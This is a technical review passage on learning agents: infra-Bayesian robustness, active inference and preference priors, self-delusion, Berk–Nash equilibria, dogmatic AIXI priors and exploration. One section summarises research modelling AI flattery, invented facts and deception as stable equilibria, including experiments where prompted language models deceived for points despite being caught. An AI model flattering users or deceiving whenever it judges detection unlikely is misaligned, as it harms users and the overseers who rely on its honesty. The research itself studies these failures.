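Updating is also more complicated than in ordinary Bayesian inference. If an agent conditioned every distribution in the set on what it observed, the worst case after an observation might differ from the worst case it had planned for, and it might abandon a plan it was right to make. The infra-Bayesian rule therefore attaches a constant to each distribution. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent adds their expected value to the constant instead of discarding them. If the set contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

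In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind that learns from rewards. In one experiment, it chose repeatedly between two arms of a gambling machine. It knew only that the first pays off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, that the second pays off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities could change at every step. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some of them chose the first arm. The comparison is weak because, as the researchers acknowledge, a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

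A second experiment included a trap. One arm gave 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The agents had to learn which was which. In a "risky" world, the arm that more often gave a point also occasionally lost the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent treated the safe and risky worlds as a set of possibilities, without assigning them probabilities. The table gives each agent's median expected loss compared with an agent that knew the true world, and the share of runs with a catastrophe. The Bayesian agents in the table always chose the arm with the highest expected reward.

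| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Median loss | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent matched the well-informed Bayesian in the mostly risky worlds and avoided the badly informed one's disaster. In the mostly safe worlds, its median loss was 99 times the Bayesian's. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 points to the loss on average, so the typical infra-Bayesian agent pulled it 99 times and the typical Bayesian once.

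These results favour caution when a prior might be badly wrong and mistakes would do great harm. They are less informative about the case where every hypothesis is false, because the badly informed Bayesian gave the risky world a weight of 1 per cent. Nobody tested an infra-Bayesian agent in a world outside its sets, where its guarantee would also fail. Someone has to choose those sets, and a set wide enough to be safe may make the agent too pessimistic to do anything useful. Aryal and colleagues' agent also handles only small problems in which the state never changes, so it could not yet track even the two-state machine.

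### What a probability means when every hypothesis is false

An agent that knows the coin is fair should give both 0.3 and 0.6 a probability of zero, so it is unclear what odds of 630,000 to 1 between them mean. *philosophy* (2011), a post on the blog Hogg's Research, summarises Gelman and Shalizi's argument that it is flawed to interpret these probabilities literally, since statisticians do not literally believe any of their models. Kruschke says the posterior shows only which parameter values are "less bad", given the models the analyst has allowed.

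The posterior gives the probability that each hypothesis is true, assuming that one of them is. This can differ greatly from the probability that a hypothesis is the best approximation when all of them are false. In the coin example, 0.6 is a better approximation than 0.3 by KL divergence whenever the real probability of heads is above 0.447. Someone who starts with a uniform prior over every possible bias and sees 100 heads in 200 tosses should be about 94 per cent sure that it is, which is odds of roughly 15 to 1. The agent that considers only 0.6 and 0.3 sees the same tosses and arrives at odds of 630,000 to 1. If it knows that both hypotheses are false, it has no reason to bet at those odds on which is the better approximation. With 0.25 and 0.75, the agent can reach odds of 59,049 to 1 even though neither hypothesis is closer to the truth.

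The odds still have a meaning when both hypotheses are false. If the agent started with equal weights, the odds are the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the observations so far, so they show which has predicted better and by how much. The agent can use them to weight the hypotheses' forecasts, and the bound on total surprisal then holds whatever the real process is. The agent's probabilities for future observations are also easier to interpret than its probabilities for hypotheses, because the next toss will settle a bet on heads, but nothing will settle a bet on whether the true bias is 0.6 when the agent already knows it is not.

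## Planning with the model, and goals written into it

To plan, a Bayesian agent uses its generative model, P, as a simulator. For each series of actions it considers, it starts from its current belief about the hidden state, uses P to predict which observations would probably follow, and scores them. It then carries out the best series, or at least its first step. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes the simulation as a rollout of the model into the future, in which every state and observation is treated as unobserved. No new observation arrives from the real process until the agent has acted, so errors in P pass into the plan uncorrected.

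Suppose a reading of "A" from the two-state machine is worth 1 point, pressing the reset button deducts 0.3 points, and the sensor has just read "A", "A", "B". If the agent presses the button, the machine will be in state A and the next reading will be "A" with probability 0.8, which gives an average of 0.5 points after the deduction. If it waits, the probability of an "A" under its model, which has a staying probability of 0.7, is 0.46. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.46 points on average, so the agent presses. The engineer, who knows that the staying probability is 0.9, calculates a probability of 0.53 for the next "A" and would wait. Simulating more futures would not help the agent, because the simulations would still use the wrong staying probability.

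The error can grow with the length of the plan. The agent thinks that a machine in state A has a 3 per cent chance of staying there for ten steps in a row, when the real chance is 35 per cent. Engineers limit such damage with *model predictive control*, in which the agent carries out only the first step of its plan, takes in the new observation and plans again. This corrects the agent's belief about the present state, but the staying probability remains 0.7 unless the agent is also learning it. (An agent that presses the button at every step cannot learn it, because the machine never gets to stay or switch by itself.)

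### Expected utility and expected free energy

Decision theory scores a plan π by its expected utility,

EU(π) = Σ P(o|π) U(o),

where U(o) is the value of observation o to the agent, and the best plan has the highest score. Active inference instead looks for the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, G. Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, give two forms of it, which agree when inference is exact. If C(o) is the *preference prior*, a probability distribution that is high for the observations the agent wants, they are

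G(π) = KL(Q(o|π)‖C(o)) + Σ Q(s|π) H[P(o|s)]

and

G(π) = −Σ Q(o|π) ln C(o) − expected information gain about s.

Q(s|π) and Q(o|π) are the agent's predictions of states and observations under the plan. In the upper formula, the KL divergence is the *risk*, and the other term is the *ambiguity*, the average entropy of the observations once the state is known. The lower formula measures how unwelcome the predicted observations are and subtracts what they would reveal about the hidden state. Observations reveal more when the state largely determines them, so *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) concludes that active inference favours observations that are both informative and predictable. If the agent is still learning P's parameters, Nuijten and colleagues' version also subtracts what the agent would learn about them by following the plan.

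The credit for information can change which action an agent chooses. Suppose the reset button is now free, and one agent strongly prefers "A" while another prefers it mildly.

| C("A") | Plan | −Σ Q(o\|π) ln C(o) | Information gain | G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | Press | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | Wait | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 0.6 | Press | 0.59 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 0.6 | Wait | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

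Pressing makes the state certain, so the agent would learn nothing from the next reading. The agent with the strong preference still presses. The agent with the weaker preference also prefers "A", but it waits because it expects to learn something. It would wait even if someone were going to scrap the machine straight after the reading. An agent that maximises expected utility values information only when it could improve a later decision, so it would press in both cases. The expected gain of 0.19 nats is a forecast from P, so an agent that overrates its sensor will expect to learn more than it can.

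Without the information gain term, G ranks plans by expected utility, with ln C(o) as the utility. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) describes expected utility theory as this special case, and *Active Inference with People* (2026) defines its reward function as the logarithm of the preference prior. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) points out that only the information gain is left when there are no preferences.

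### A prior that does not describe the world

Papers on active inference often write the preference prior, C, as P(o), with the same letter as the agent's model of the world. An agent with a C("A") of 0.8 may still predict "A" with a probability of only 0.46 if it waits. The two numbers don't conflict, because 0.8 expresses a goal rather than a forecast. Parr and Friston store the likelihood, the transition probabilities and the preferences in three separate arrays. The first two are supposed to match the real process, and the agent can learn them from observations. If it adjusted C in the same way, it would come to want whatever usually happened.

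A forecast can also serve as a goal if it can't be revised. In the comments on Alexander's post on free energy, Eli Sennesh described a simulation in which Friston had a car learn, through perception alone, to expect a certain route up a hill. Friston then switched off perceptual updating, so the car could reduce its free energy only by driving the route. Sennesh called this "downright cheating", but it shows how an expectation turns into a goal.

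*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning, and *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian* (2026) gives every predicted observation a goal prior. Parr and Friston compare two ways of using such a prior, written C. With expected free energy, C influences only the choice of plan. With what they call *generalised* free energy, C is part of the generative model and shifts the agent's beliefs about the future towards the preferred outcomes, but leaves its beliefs about the past unchanged.

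A simulation compared an agent that uses expected free energy with one that uses generalised free energy. Each agent was a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze. The reward is usually in the left arm in one context and in the right arm in the other, and a cue in a third arm reveals the context. Both agents went to the cue and then to the correct arm. At the start, however, the agent with expected free energy believed it would stay at the cue, while the agent with generalised free energy believed it would end up in one of the arms that might hold the reward. The second, more optimistic forecast was better here because the agent could act to make it come true.

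Optimism is more harmful when the outcome depends on chance. Nuijten and colleagues describe *optimistic inference*, in which an agent treats reaching its goal as something it has already observed. Suppose a machine is in state B, and the agent assumes that the machine will be in A at the next step. If the agent also assumes that nobody presses the button, it infers by Bayes' rule that the machine is certain to switch by itself, although the probability of this under P is only 0.3. Believing this, the agent would see no reason to pay for a reset.

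Nuijten and colleagues' own method multiplies the predictive model by a preference prior and by further "epistemic" priors, which depend on the agent's current uncertainty, such as the entropy of the states it predicts. They prove that minimising the variational free energy of this product minimises expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs. Only the predictive model in the product describes how the world works.

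### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Someone has to choose the preference prior. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that variational inference does not determine the function describing what the agent should aim for, even though the agent's behaviour depends on it. Torresan and colleagues tested four choices in a three-by-three grid. The agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right in four moves. They could see where they were but had to learn what each move did. Six of the 256 possible sequences of moves reach the goal.

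A *hard* preference put nearly all the probability on one tile, and a *soft* one spread it across the tiles according to their distance from the goal. With *goal shaping*, the agent had a different preference for each time step, which marked out a route. Ten agents of each kind practised for 200 episodes.

Agents with hard, shaped preferences all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped preferences, some agents still failed occasionally late in the experiment. Agents without shaping learned more slowly, and their success rate fell sharply around episode 50. After that, at least 60 per cent of them succeeded in most episodes. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did marginally better than those with hard ones, but the difference means little with ten agents of each kind. The agents without shaping learned more about the effects of their moves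 and discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that this might help such agents if a route became blocked, but did not test it.

The unshaped agents also came to rate some failing sequences above successful ones. Suppose a hard preference gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01. A familiar, successful route crosses three other tiles before reaching the goal. Since the agent is certain it will be on each of them, each adds 4.6 nats of risk, and the whole route has a risk of 13.9. If the agent has hardly tried a sequence, it may predict all nine tiles with equal probability at each step. This uncertainty lowers the risk to 1.9 nats per step, or 7.6 over four steps, so the unfamiliar sequence scores better even if it fails.

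This happens to encourage exploration, and it rarely hurt the agents' performance, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that included it at that step. But it also means that a plan with a low risk score does not always lead to the goal. Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing a preference prior amounts to designing a reward function, and that soft preferences and goal shaping correspond to familiar ways of giving a learning agent more frequent guidance.

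### Coding utility as probability

Alexander had wondered which probability distribution could be equivalent to a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, answered in the 2018 discussion with the formula

P(w) ∝ exp(U(w)),

where w is a possible world. Each extra paperclip might make a world 10 per cent more probable, or twice as probable if the agent wants paperclips badly. Christiano said that maximising expected log probability under this distribution is exactly the same as maximising expected utility.

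The commenter vV_Vv objected with an example. There are two possible worlds, with utilities of 0.001 and 0. Action A leads to the better world with probability 0.99 and action B with probability 0.5, so expected utility favours A. But the utilities are so close that P gives each world a probability of almost exactly one half, which B's outcomes match almost perfectly. If Q is the distribution of outcomes that an action produces, the possible scores are as follows.

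| Score | Action A | Action B | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility (higher is better) | 0.00099 | 0.00050 | A |
| Σ Q(w) ln P(w) (higher is better) | −0.6927 | −0.6931 | A |
| Σ P(w) ln Q(w) (higher is better) | −2.31 | −0.69 | B |
| KL(Q‖P) (lower is better) | 0.64 | 0.00 | B |

Christiano's claim is correct if we average over the action's outcomes, as in Σ Q(w) ln P(w), because ln P(w) is U(w) minus a constant. vV_Vv calculated Σ P(w) ln Q(w) instead, and acknowledged that swapping the distributions gives A, but said that inference does not normally work that way. Variational inference does average over Q, but it minimises the KL divergence, which also favours a high-entropy Q, and B has the lower divergence in either direction. Christiano conceded that his formulation favours actions that generate a lot of entropy, and proposed a less elegant one that uses the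 expected utility of each sequence of actions.

The objection also applies to expected free energy, G. If the agent can see which world it is in, the ambiguity is zero and G equals KL(Q‖P), with P as the preference prior, so the agent chooses B. Another reader, Bird Concept, gave a simpler example of the same worry. Someone who values apples at 3 units and oranges at 1 wants only apples, but an agent that minimises the divergence from 75 per cent apples and 25 per cent oranges wants a mixture in those proportions.

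vV_Vv also pointed out that utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying them all by 10,000 leaves every choice based on expected utility unchanged, but it makes P almost certain of the better world, and KL(Q‖P) then favours A. Christiano agreed that preferences determine behaviour in his scheme only together with a "temperature", which sets how strongly the agent wants things compared with everything else in the formula.

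Christiano also separated two procedures that people describe as minimising prediction error. In the first, the agent turns its preferences into optimistic beliefs, adjusts its beliefs to reduce error, and then does what it believes it will do. He regarded this as just another way to program an agent that forms beliefs and then acts to get what it wants. In the second, the agent plans its actions to reduce its future prediction error, which might lead it to read a textbook or lock itself in a dark room. Christiano thought that Friston meant the second procedure, doubted that people work that way, and warned against treating evidence for the first as evidence for the second.

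### The dark room

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, concludes from the dark-room puzzle that perception and action must involve more than reducing surprise. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* replies, as Sennesh does, that surprise is relative to a model, and adds that some of the beliefs that make a dark room surprising can be innate.

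The preference prior, C, makes this reply precise. Suppose an agent can stay in a room that is always dark or go outside, where it sees one of four equally common daylight scenes. If C gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the scenes, the average surprise under C is 4.6 nats per step in the room and 1.4 outside, so the agent leaves, even though the room is perfectly predictable. If C gives darkness 0.96 and each scene 0.01, the agent stays. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a human does not expect to spend long periods in the dark, although a bat might. An agent with no preferences would still go outside to gain information.

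The reply is logically sound, but most of the explanation now comes from C. Minimising free energy does not determine whether C belongs to a human or a bat. Stuart Armstrong, another participant in the 2018 discussion, observed that free energy can account for someone eating sushi, eating a hamburger or skipping lunch. He did not think this made the theory empty, any more than weather forecasting is empty because it sometimes predicts sun and sometimes snow. But the theory needs other inputs to predict anything, and preferences are an obvious candidate.

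Some versions of the reply are weaker. In a passage quoted by a commenter, Friston concedes that agents would like to stay in the dark, and says that hunger and thirst eventually force them out. Alexander objected that if everyone wanted to rest in bed and only grudgingly did what survival required, the world would look very different. According to *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, others have suggested that agents leave because they optimistically expect information and utility outside. The paper objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would be equally "optimistic" about sitting in the dark.

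### Actions as interventions

An agent's model may include its own actions alongside states and observations, especially if it learned the model by watching someone else act. The agent must then not treat its own actions as evidence about the hidden state. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why with an example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in it.

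Suppose an agent uses this model to imitate the expert without knowing where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 0.5, so the agent picks one at random, say box 1. If it updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have become just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The expert's choice was evidence because the location of the prize caused it, but the location had no influence on the agent's random choice.

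The remedy is to treat the agent's own action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which cuts the link from the hidden state to the action. If θ is the unknown fact about the world, such as the location of the prize, the two updates are

P(θ|a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a|θ) P(o|θ, a)

P(θ|do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o|θ, a).

The intervention removes the factor P(a|θ), so the agent learns only from the results of its action. Before it opens box 1, it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to the prize being there.

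The delusion can persist despite contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, one of which pays off with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent of the time. If the agent pulls arm 3 at random and gets nothing, its probability that arm 3 is the best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. If it treats its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 0.33, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, while getting no reward would be only a third as likely.

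In three runs of 20 pulls each, the agent that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm twice, pulling it 19 times in one of those runs. The agent that treated its actions as interventions explored more and was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of each run. Three runs are only an illustration, but the calculation for a single pull shows why the delusion sustains itself.

A joint probability distribution does not contain enough information to make this correction. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the expert's recordings could look the same, but the agent would be right to expect a prize in whichever box it chose. The agent therefore needs to know what causes what. The Bayes filter for a POMDP already includes this causal information, because it uses the action only to select transition probabilities. When the agent presses the reset button, it learns that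 the machine is now in A, but nothing about where the machine was before.

Language models are vulnerable to the problem because they learn from text whose writers knew things they did not state. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that guesses at random that a paper's author is called Maxwell, then treats its own guess as evidence and repeats the name with confidence. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. For other cases, they propose training in which the model acts and an expert with the hidden information shows what the right action would have been, since recordings of the expert alone are not enough in general.

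Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also be wrong about its own future actions. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, and half of those who start with a heart do. A model trained on these players and asked to act like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet it would always win if it started with a diamond, because it would then choose two more.

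Their remedy for both problems is to retrain the model on its own actions. In data from its own games, a first diamond always leads to a win, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half the time. This rises to two thirds after a second round of retraining and four fifths after a third. Retraining also eliminates self-delusion, because the model's actions in the new data no longer carry information that only the expert had.

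## Learning from observations that the agent's own actions select

Most convergence theorems assume that the agent's actions do not affect what it observes. When an agent acts on its beliefs, they help determine what it observes, so a false belief can keep the agent from encountering the evidence against it. This can happen even if the agent updates exactly and its hypotheses include the real process.

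### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses again and again between two options. The safe option always pays 0.5 points. The risky one pays 1 point if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It really succeeds with probability 0.8, but the agent gives that hypothesis a weight of only 0.2. The other 0.8 goes to the hypothesis that it succeeds with probability 0.2. By the agent's calculation, the risky option is worth

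0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 points,

so an agent that considers only the next payoff takes the safe option. Both hypotheses predict that the safe option will pay 0.5, so the payoff doesn't favour either of them. After a million choices the agent still gives the truth a weight of 0.2, and it has lost an average of 0.3 points per choice.

The mixture bound still holds. Because the agent gives the real process a weight of 0.2, its total prediction error can be at most ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. Here the error is zero because the agent predicts every payoff correctly. Its forecasts of its own future also match the truth, which is all that a theorem about merging opinions could guarantee. The agent is wrong only about what it would observe if it acted differently.

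A farsighted agent also considers how it could use the information. Each success of the risky option would multiply the odds on 0.8 by four, and each failure would divide them by four. The agent starts with odds of 1 to 4, so one success would make the two options look equally good, and a second would make the risky one look better. By the agent's own estimate, the first try yields 0.18 points less on average than the other option. Working backwards from the last choice shows that the try is still worthwhile if at least eight choices remain, including the present one. If the choices never end and each payoff counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, that fraction must be above about 0.86 for the try to be worthwhile.

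Farsighted agents can also end up with the false belief. If the fraction is 0.9, the agent tries the risky option but abandons it for good as soon as failures outnumber successes. Since the option really succeeds with probability 0.8, this happens to one agent in four. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, credit economic research going back to the 1970s with showing that agents can choose optimally and still end up with incorrect beliefs when experiments are costly.

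### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo's theory also covers agents whose hypotheses are all false. By Berk's theorem, such an agent comes to favour the hypotheses closest to the real process. But when the agent's actions select the data, its behaviour can change which hypotheses are closest, and that behaviour depends on its beliefs.

A *Berk–Nash equilibrium* is a pattern of behaviour that fits together with a belief in two ways. The behaviour is optimal given the belief, and the belief gives weight only to hypotheses that fit best the data that the behaviour generates. For a single agent, the best hypotheses θ are those that minimise

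K(θ) = Σ σ(a) KL(P*(o|a)‖P_θ(o|a)),

where σ(a) is the share of the time that the agent takes action a. An action that the agent never takes has a share of zero, so the formula places no restriction on beliefs about its results. Always taking the safe option is therefore an equilibrium for the agent above. Both of its hypotheses have a divergence of zero, so it may keep a weight of 0.2 on the true one, and with that weight the safe option looks best.

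One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a monopolist that has no costs and can charge a price of 2 or 10. On average, it sells 34 units and earns 68 at a price of 2, and sells 2 units and earns 20 at a price of 10. The monopolist assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both prices has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges, so the real process is not among its hypotheses.

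If the monopolist always charges 2, the best fit is a = 40 and b = 3. This fit gives the right sales at that price but predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist switches to 10. If it always charges 10, it learns that it sells 2 units at that price. Every line that fits this fact predicts revenue of more than 53 at a price of 2, so the monopolist switches back.

The only equilibrium is to charge a price of 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and a price of 10 in the other. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at both prices, so the monopolist has no reason to prefer either. It keeps charging both prices forever and never learns that one brings in more than three times as much revenue as the other.

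Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game that meets their conditions has at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium, and that if Bayesian agents' behaviour converges, it converges to such an equilibrium. The agents' behaviour may never converge, and agents that always optimise exactly may be unable to reach some equilibria.

### Applying the theory to AI systems

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use this theory in *Epistemic Traps* to explain why AI systems flatter, invent facts and deceive. They write Q for the real process, which is P* in this report, and Q_θ for the agent's hypotheses about it. Their Q is not the approximate posterior that Q usually stands for.

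In one model of flattery, an agent can either agree with or correct a user who says something false. The agent considers only hypotheses in which agreeing earns approval with probability θ and correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the real probabilities are 0.6 for agreeing and 0.9 for correcting. An agent that always agrees finds that θ = 0.6 fits best. It infers that correcting would earn approval only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects infers that agreeing would earn approval only 10 per cent of the time, so it keeps correcting. Both habits are equilibria, although correcting earns more approval.

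If the real chances were 0.2 and 0.4, each habit would make the other look better, and neither would last. Xu and colleagues prove that agreeing is ruled out as long-run behaviour only if agreeing succeeds less than half the time and correcting succeeds more than half the time. To explain invented facts, they reuse the proof and relabel the two actions as a fluent falsehood and a truthful answer.

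The proof depends on the tied hypotheses, which Xu and colleagues chose as a simple representative case. An agent that could represent the two chances separately would escape this trap, but it could still get stuck as the agent with the safe option does, because it might never try correcting. Xu and colleagues leave this possibility out of their comparison with a correct model by assuming that the agent already knows the real chances.

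In their model of deception, the agent earns 10 points for acting honestly. If it deceives, it earns 100 points when it succeeds and loses 100 when someone catches it. Deception is worth more than honesty if the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45.

The real chance that deception fails is higher than 0.45, but the agent considers only chances within some range. If the whole range is below 0.45, the agent deceives forever, because repeated failures can only push its belief to the top of the range. If the whole range is above 0.45, it never deceives. If the range includes values on both sides of 0.45, honesty is an equilibrium and deception isn't.

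Xu and colleagues call this last case "brittle alignment" because an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk, so nothing would contradict an optimistic belief if it held one. They show that deception is still *rationalizable*, a weaker property than being an equilibrium. Every action that persists in the long run must be rationalizable, but a rationalizable action need not persist. If a Bayesian agent with this range kept deceiving, it would get caught at the real rate, conclude that the risk is above 0.45, and stop.

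The experiments used six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without retraining them. Each model made 50 choices in a row, with its last ten choices and their rewards in the prompt. In the first experiment, agreeing with a false statement and correcting it each had a set probability of earning a reward, and the experiment varied both probabilities.

| Chance of reward for agreeing | Chance of reward for correcting | Prediction | Behaviour of the models |
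| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below half | Above half | Always correct | Almost never agreed |
| Above half | Below half | Always agree | Nearly always agreed |
| Above half | Above half | Either habit can last | Varied widely between runs |
| Below half | Below half | Neither habit lasts | Switched most often |

The results fit the predictions, but so would the results of a much simpler agent that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure. The experiment did not measure the models' expectations about the action they weren't taking. It therefore gives little evidence that the models have the tied hypotheses in the theorem.

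The second experiment used the deception game and set the models' beliefs by prompt. One prompt described an optimistic agent that puts the risk of getting caught below 10 per cent and rarely changes its mind, "even after failures". Models with this prompt deceived almost every time, even when getting caught was certain. Another described a pessimistic agent that puts the risk above 90 per cent and makes safety its highest priority. Models with this prompt almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. A third told the models to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10 and 60 per cent. These models deceived less as the real risk rose, but often did not stop completely when it passed 45 per cent.

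These results show that the models acted on beliefs they had been told to hold, but not that training produces such beliefs or that a model without these instructions would ignore its failures. Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot represent optimistic beliefs about deception. But the threshold of 0.45 depends on the payoffs. If successful deception earned 2,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.95, and an agent that put the risk at 92 per cent would deceive. A designer would have to choose a range of beliefs pessimistic enough to prevent deception under any payoffs the agent might face.

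### AIXI and dogmatic priors

The idealised agent AIXI fully accounts for the value of information, as calculated under its prior. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can still fail to explore.

Their proof starts from any computable policy π, good or bad, and an ordinary AIXI prior. They add an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but pays nothing forever after the agent first departs from it. They call this outcome "hell". The *dogmatic prior* gives the added environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε can be any small positive number. (In this theory the weights may add up to less than 1.)

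If ε = 0.1, the odds in favour of the added environment are ten to one. These odds never change while the agent follows π, because the two alternatives give its observations the same probability. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so departing from π is worth at most 1/11, or about 0.09, per step, even if the agent would earn the maximum reward whenever the added environment is not the true one. The agent therefore follows π for as long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 per step by doing so.

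The dogmatic agent can do worse than random guessing. Suppose it earns 1 point for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third digit right. The agent sticks to π and earns an average of 1/3 point per digit, while random guessing would earn 1/2. A longer future helped with the risky option, but it doesn't help here because the agent thinks its first departure from π will probably leave it unable to use what it learns.

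The same prior does little harm to prediction. It reduces the weight of each ordinary hypothesis by at most a factor of 20, which adds at most ln 20 (about 3 nats) to the mixture bound. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still learns the value of the policy it follows. But it generally does not learn the value of actions it never takes, so more data from the same policy may not correct its prior.

Dogmatic priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should consider the universal computers behind them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The problem also extends beyond AIXI, since any Bayesian mixture over environments that respond to actions can become dogmatic under an arbitrary change of weights. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this even when the agent's class does not include the mixture. The proof pairs each environment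 with a copy that punishes departures from π, and gives the copy much more weight.

### Bad bootstraps

An agent's false beliefs can lead it to avoid the observations that would correct them, even without such a deliberately bad prior. In *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) simulated agents that move like bacteria searching for the source of a chemical. At each step, an agent observes whether it is facing up or down the chemical gradient. It can then *run* (move forward) or *tumble* (turn in a random direction). A good strategy is to run when facing up the gradient and tumble when facing down.

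The agents started with random beliefs about the effects of running and tumbling, and learned from experience. All of them preferred to face up the gradient, but they chose their actions in four ways. Goal-directed agents considered only this preference, and information-seeking agents considered only what they would learn about the effects of their actions. A third group minimised expected free energy, which combines both considerations, and a fourth acted at random.

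Tschantz and colleagues stopped the learning after 4,000 steps and tested each model for another 1,000. All the agents chose actions by expected free energy during the test, so any differences came from the models they had learned. Among the goal-directed learners, 36 per cent failed to get even 50 units closer to a source that was initially 400 units away. None of the other learners failed. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference.

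Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models, chosen at random. This agent believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing up the gradient, so it always tumbled and never found out what running would do. They call such a cycle a *bad bootstrap*. The same problem arises with the safe and risky options, except that here the agent's false belief came from a random start and limited early experience.

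They then gave this model to an agent that minimised expected free energy. The agent tumbled for about 900 steps, and as it learned more about tumbling, it expected to learn less from the next tumble. Eventually, it expected to learn enough from running to outweigh the apparent advantage of tumbling. It ran, discovered that running kept it facing up the gradient, and continued to run.

The goal-directed agents learned the least accurate models overall, but they made the smallest errors when predicting the effects of the actions they chose themselves. An agent that checked its model only against its own experience would therefore find little evidence that the model was wrong. Random and information-seeking agents learned the most accurate models, but took more steps to learn to reach the source than the agents that minimised expected free energy. Random exploration worked well partly because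 there were few situations to learn about. In a larger simulated environment, the information-seeking agents learned much more accurate models than the random ones.

### What exploration can repair

Occasional random actions would also keep the agent with the safe option from getting stuck on it. If the agent tried the risky option in 1 per cent of its choices, it would come to prefer that option after between three and four tries on average, which would take about 330 choices. If the risky option were really the worse one, with a success rate of 0.2, the agent would keep losing a small amount to these random tries forever, an average of 0.003 points per choice.

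*Thompson sampling* reduces this waste. The agent samples a hypothesis from its posterior and acts as if it were true. It would take the risky option with probability 0.2 at first, more often after successes and less often after failures. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a way to alleviate AIXI's failures. Under the dogmatic prior, even one departure from π could be enough to correct the agent's belief, because any later reward above zero would rule out the environment that was supposed to give none.

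Exploration is less effective when every hypothesis is false. If the monopolist tested both prices equally often, its best fit would be a = 39 and b = 3.5. These values give the wrong sales at both prices, but they predict revenue of 64 at a price of 2 and 40 at a price of 10, so the monopolist would correctly choose 2. If it then charged only 2 and kept learning, the new data would gradually outweigh the test data, and a price of 10 would start to look better again. To prevent this permanently, the monopolist would need to consider a wider range of hypotheses.

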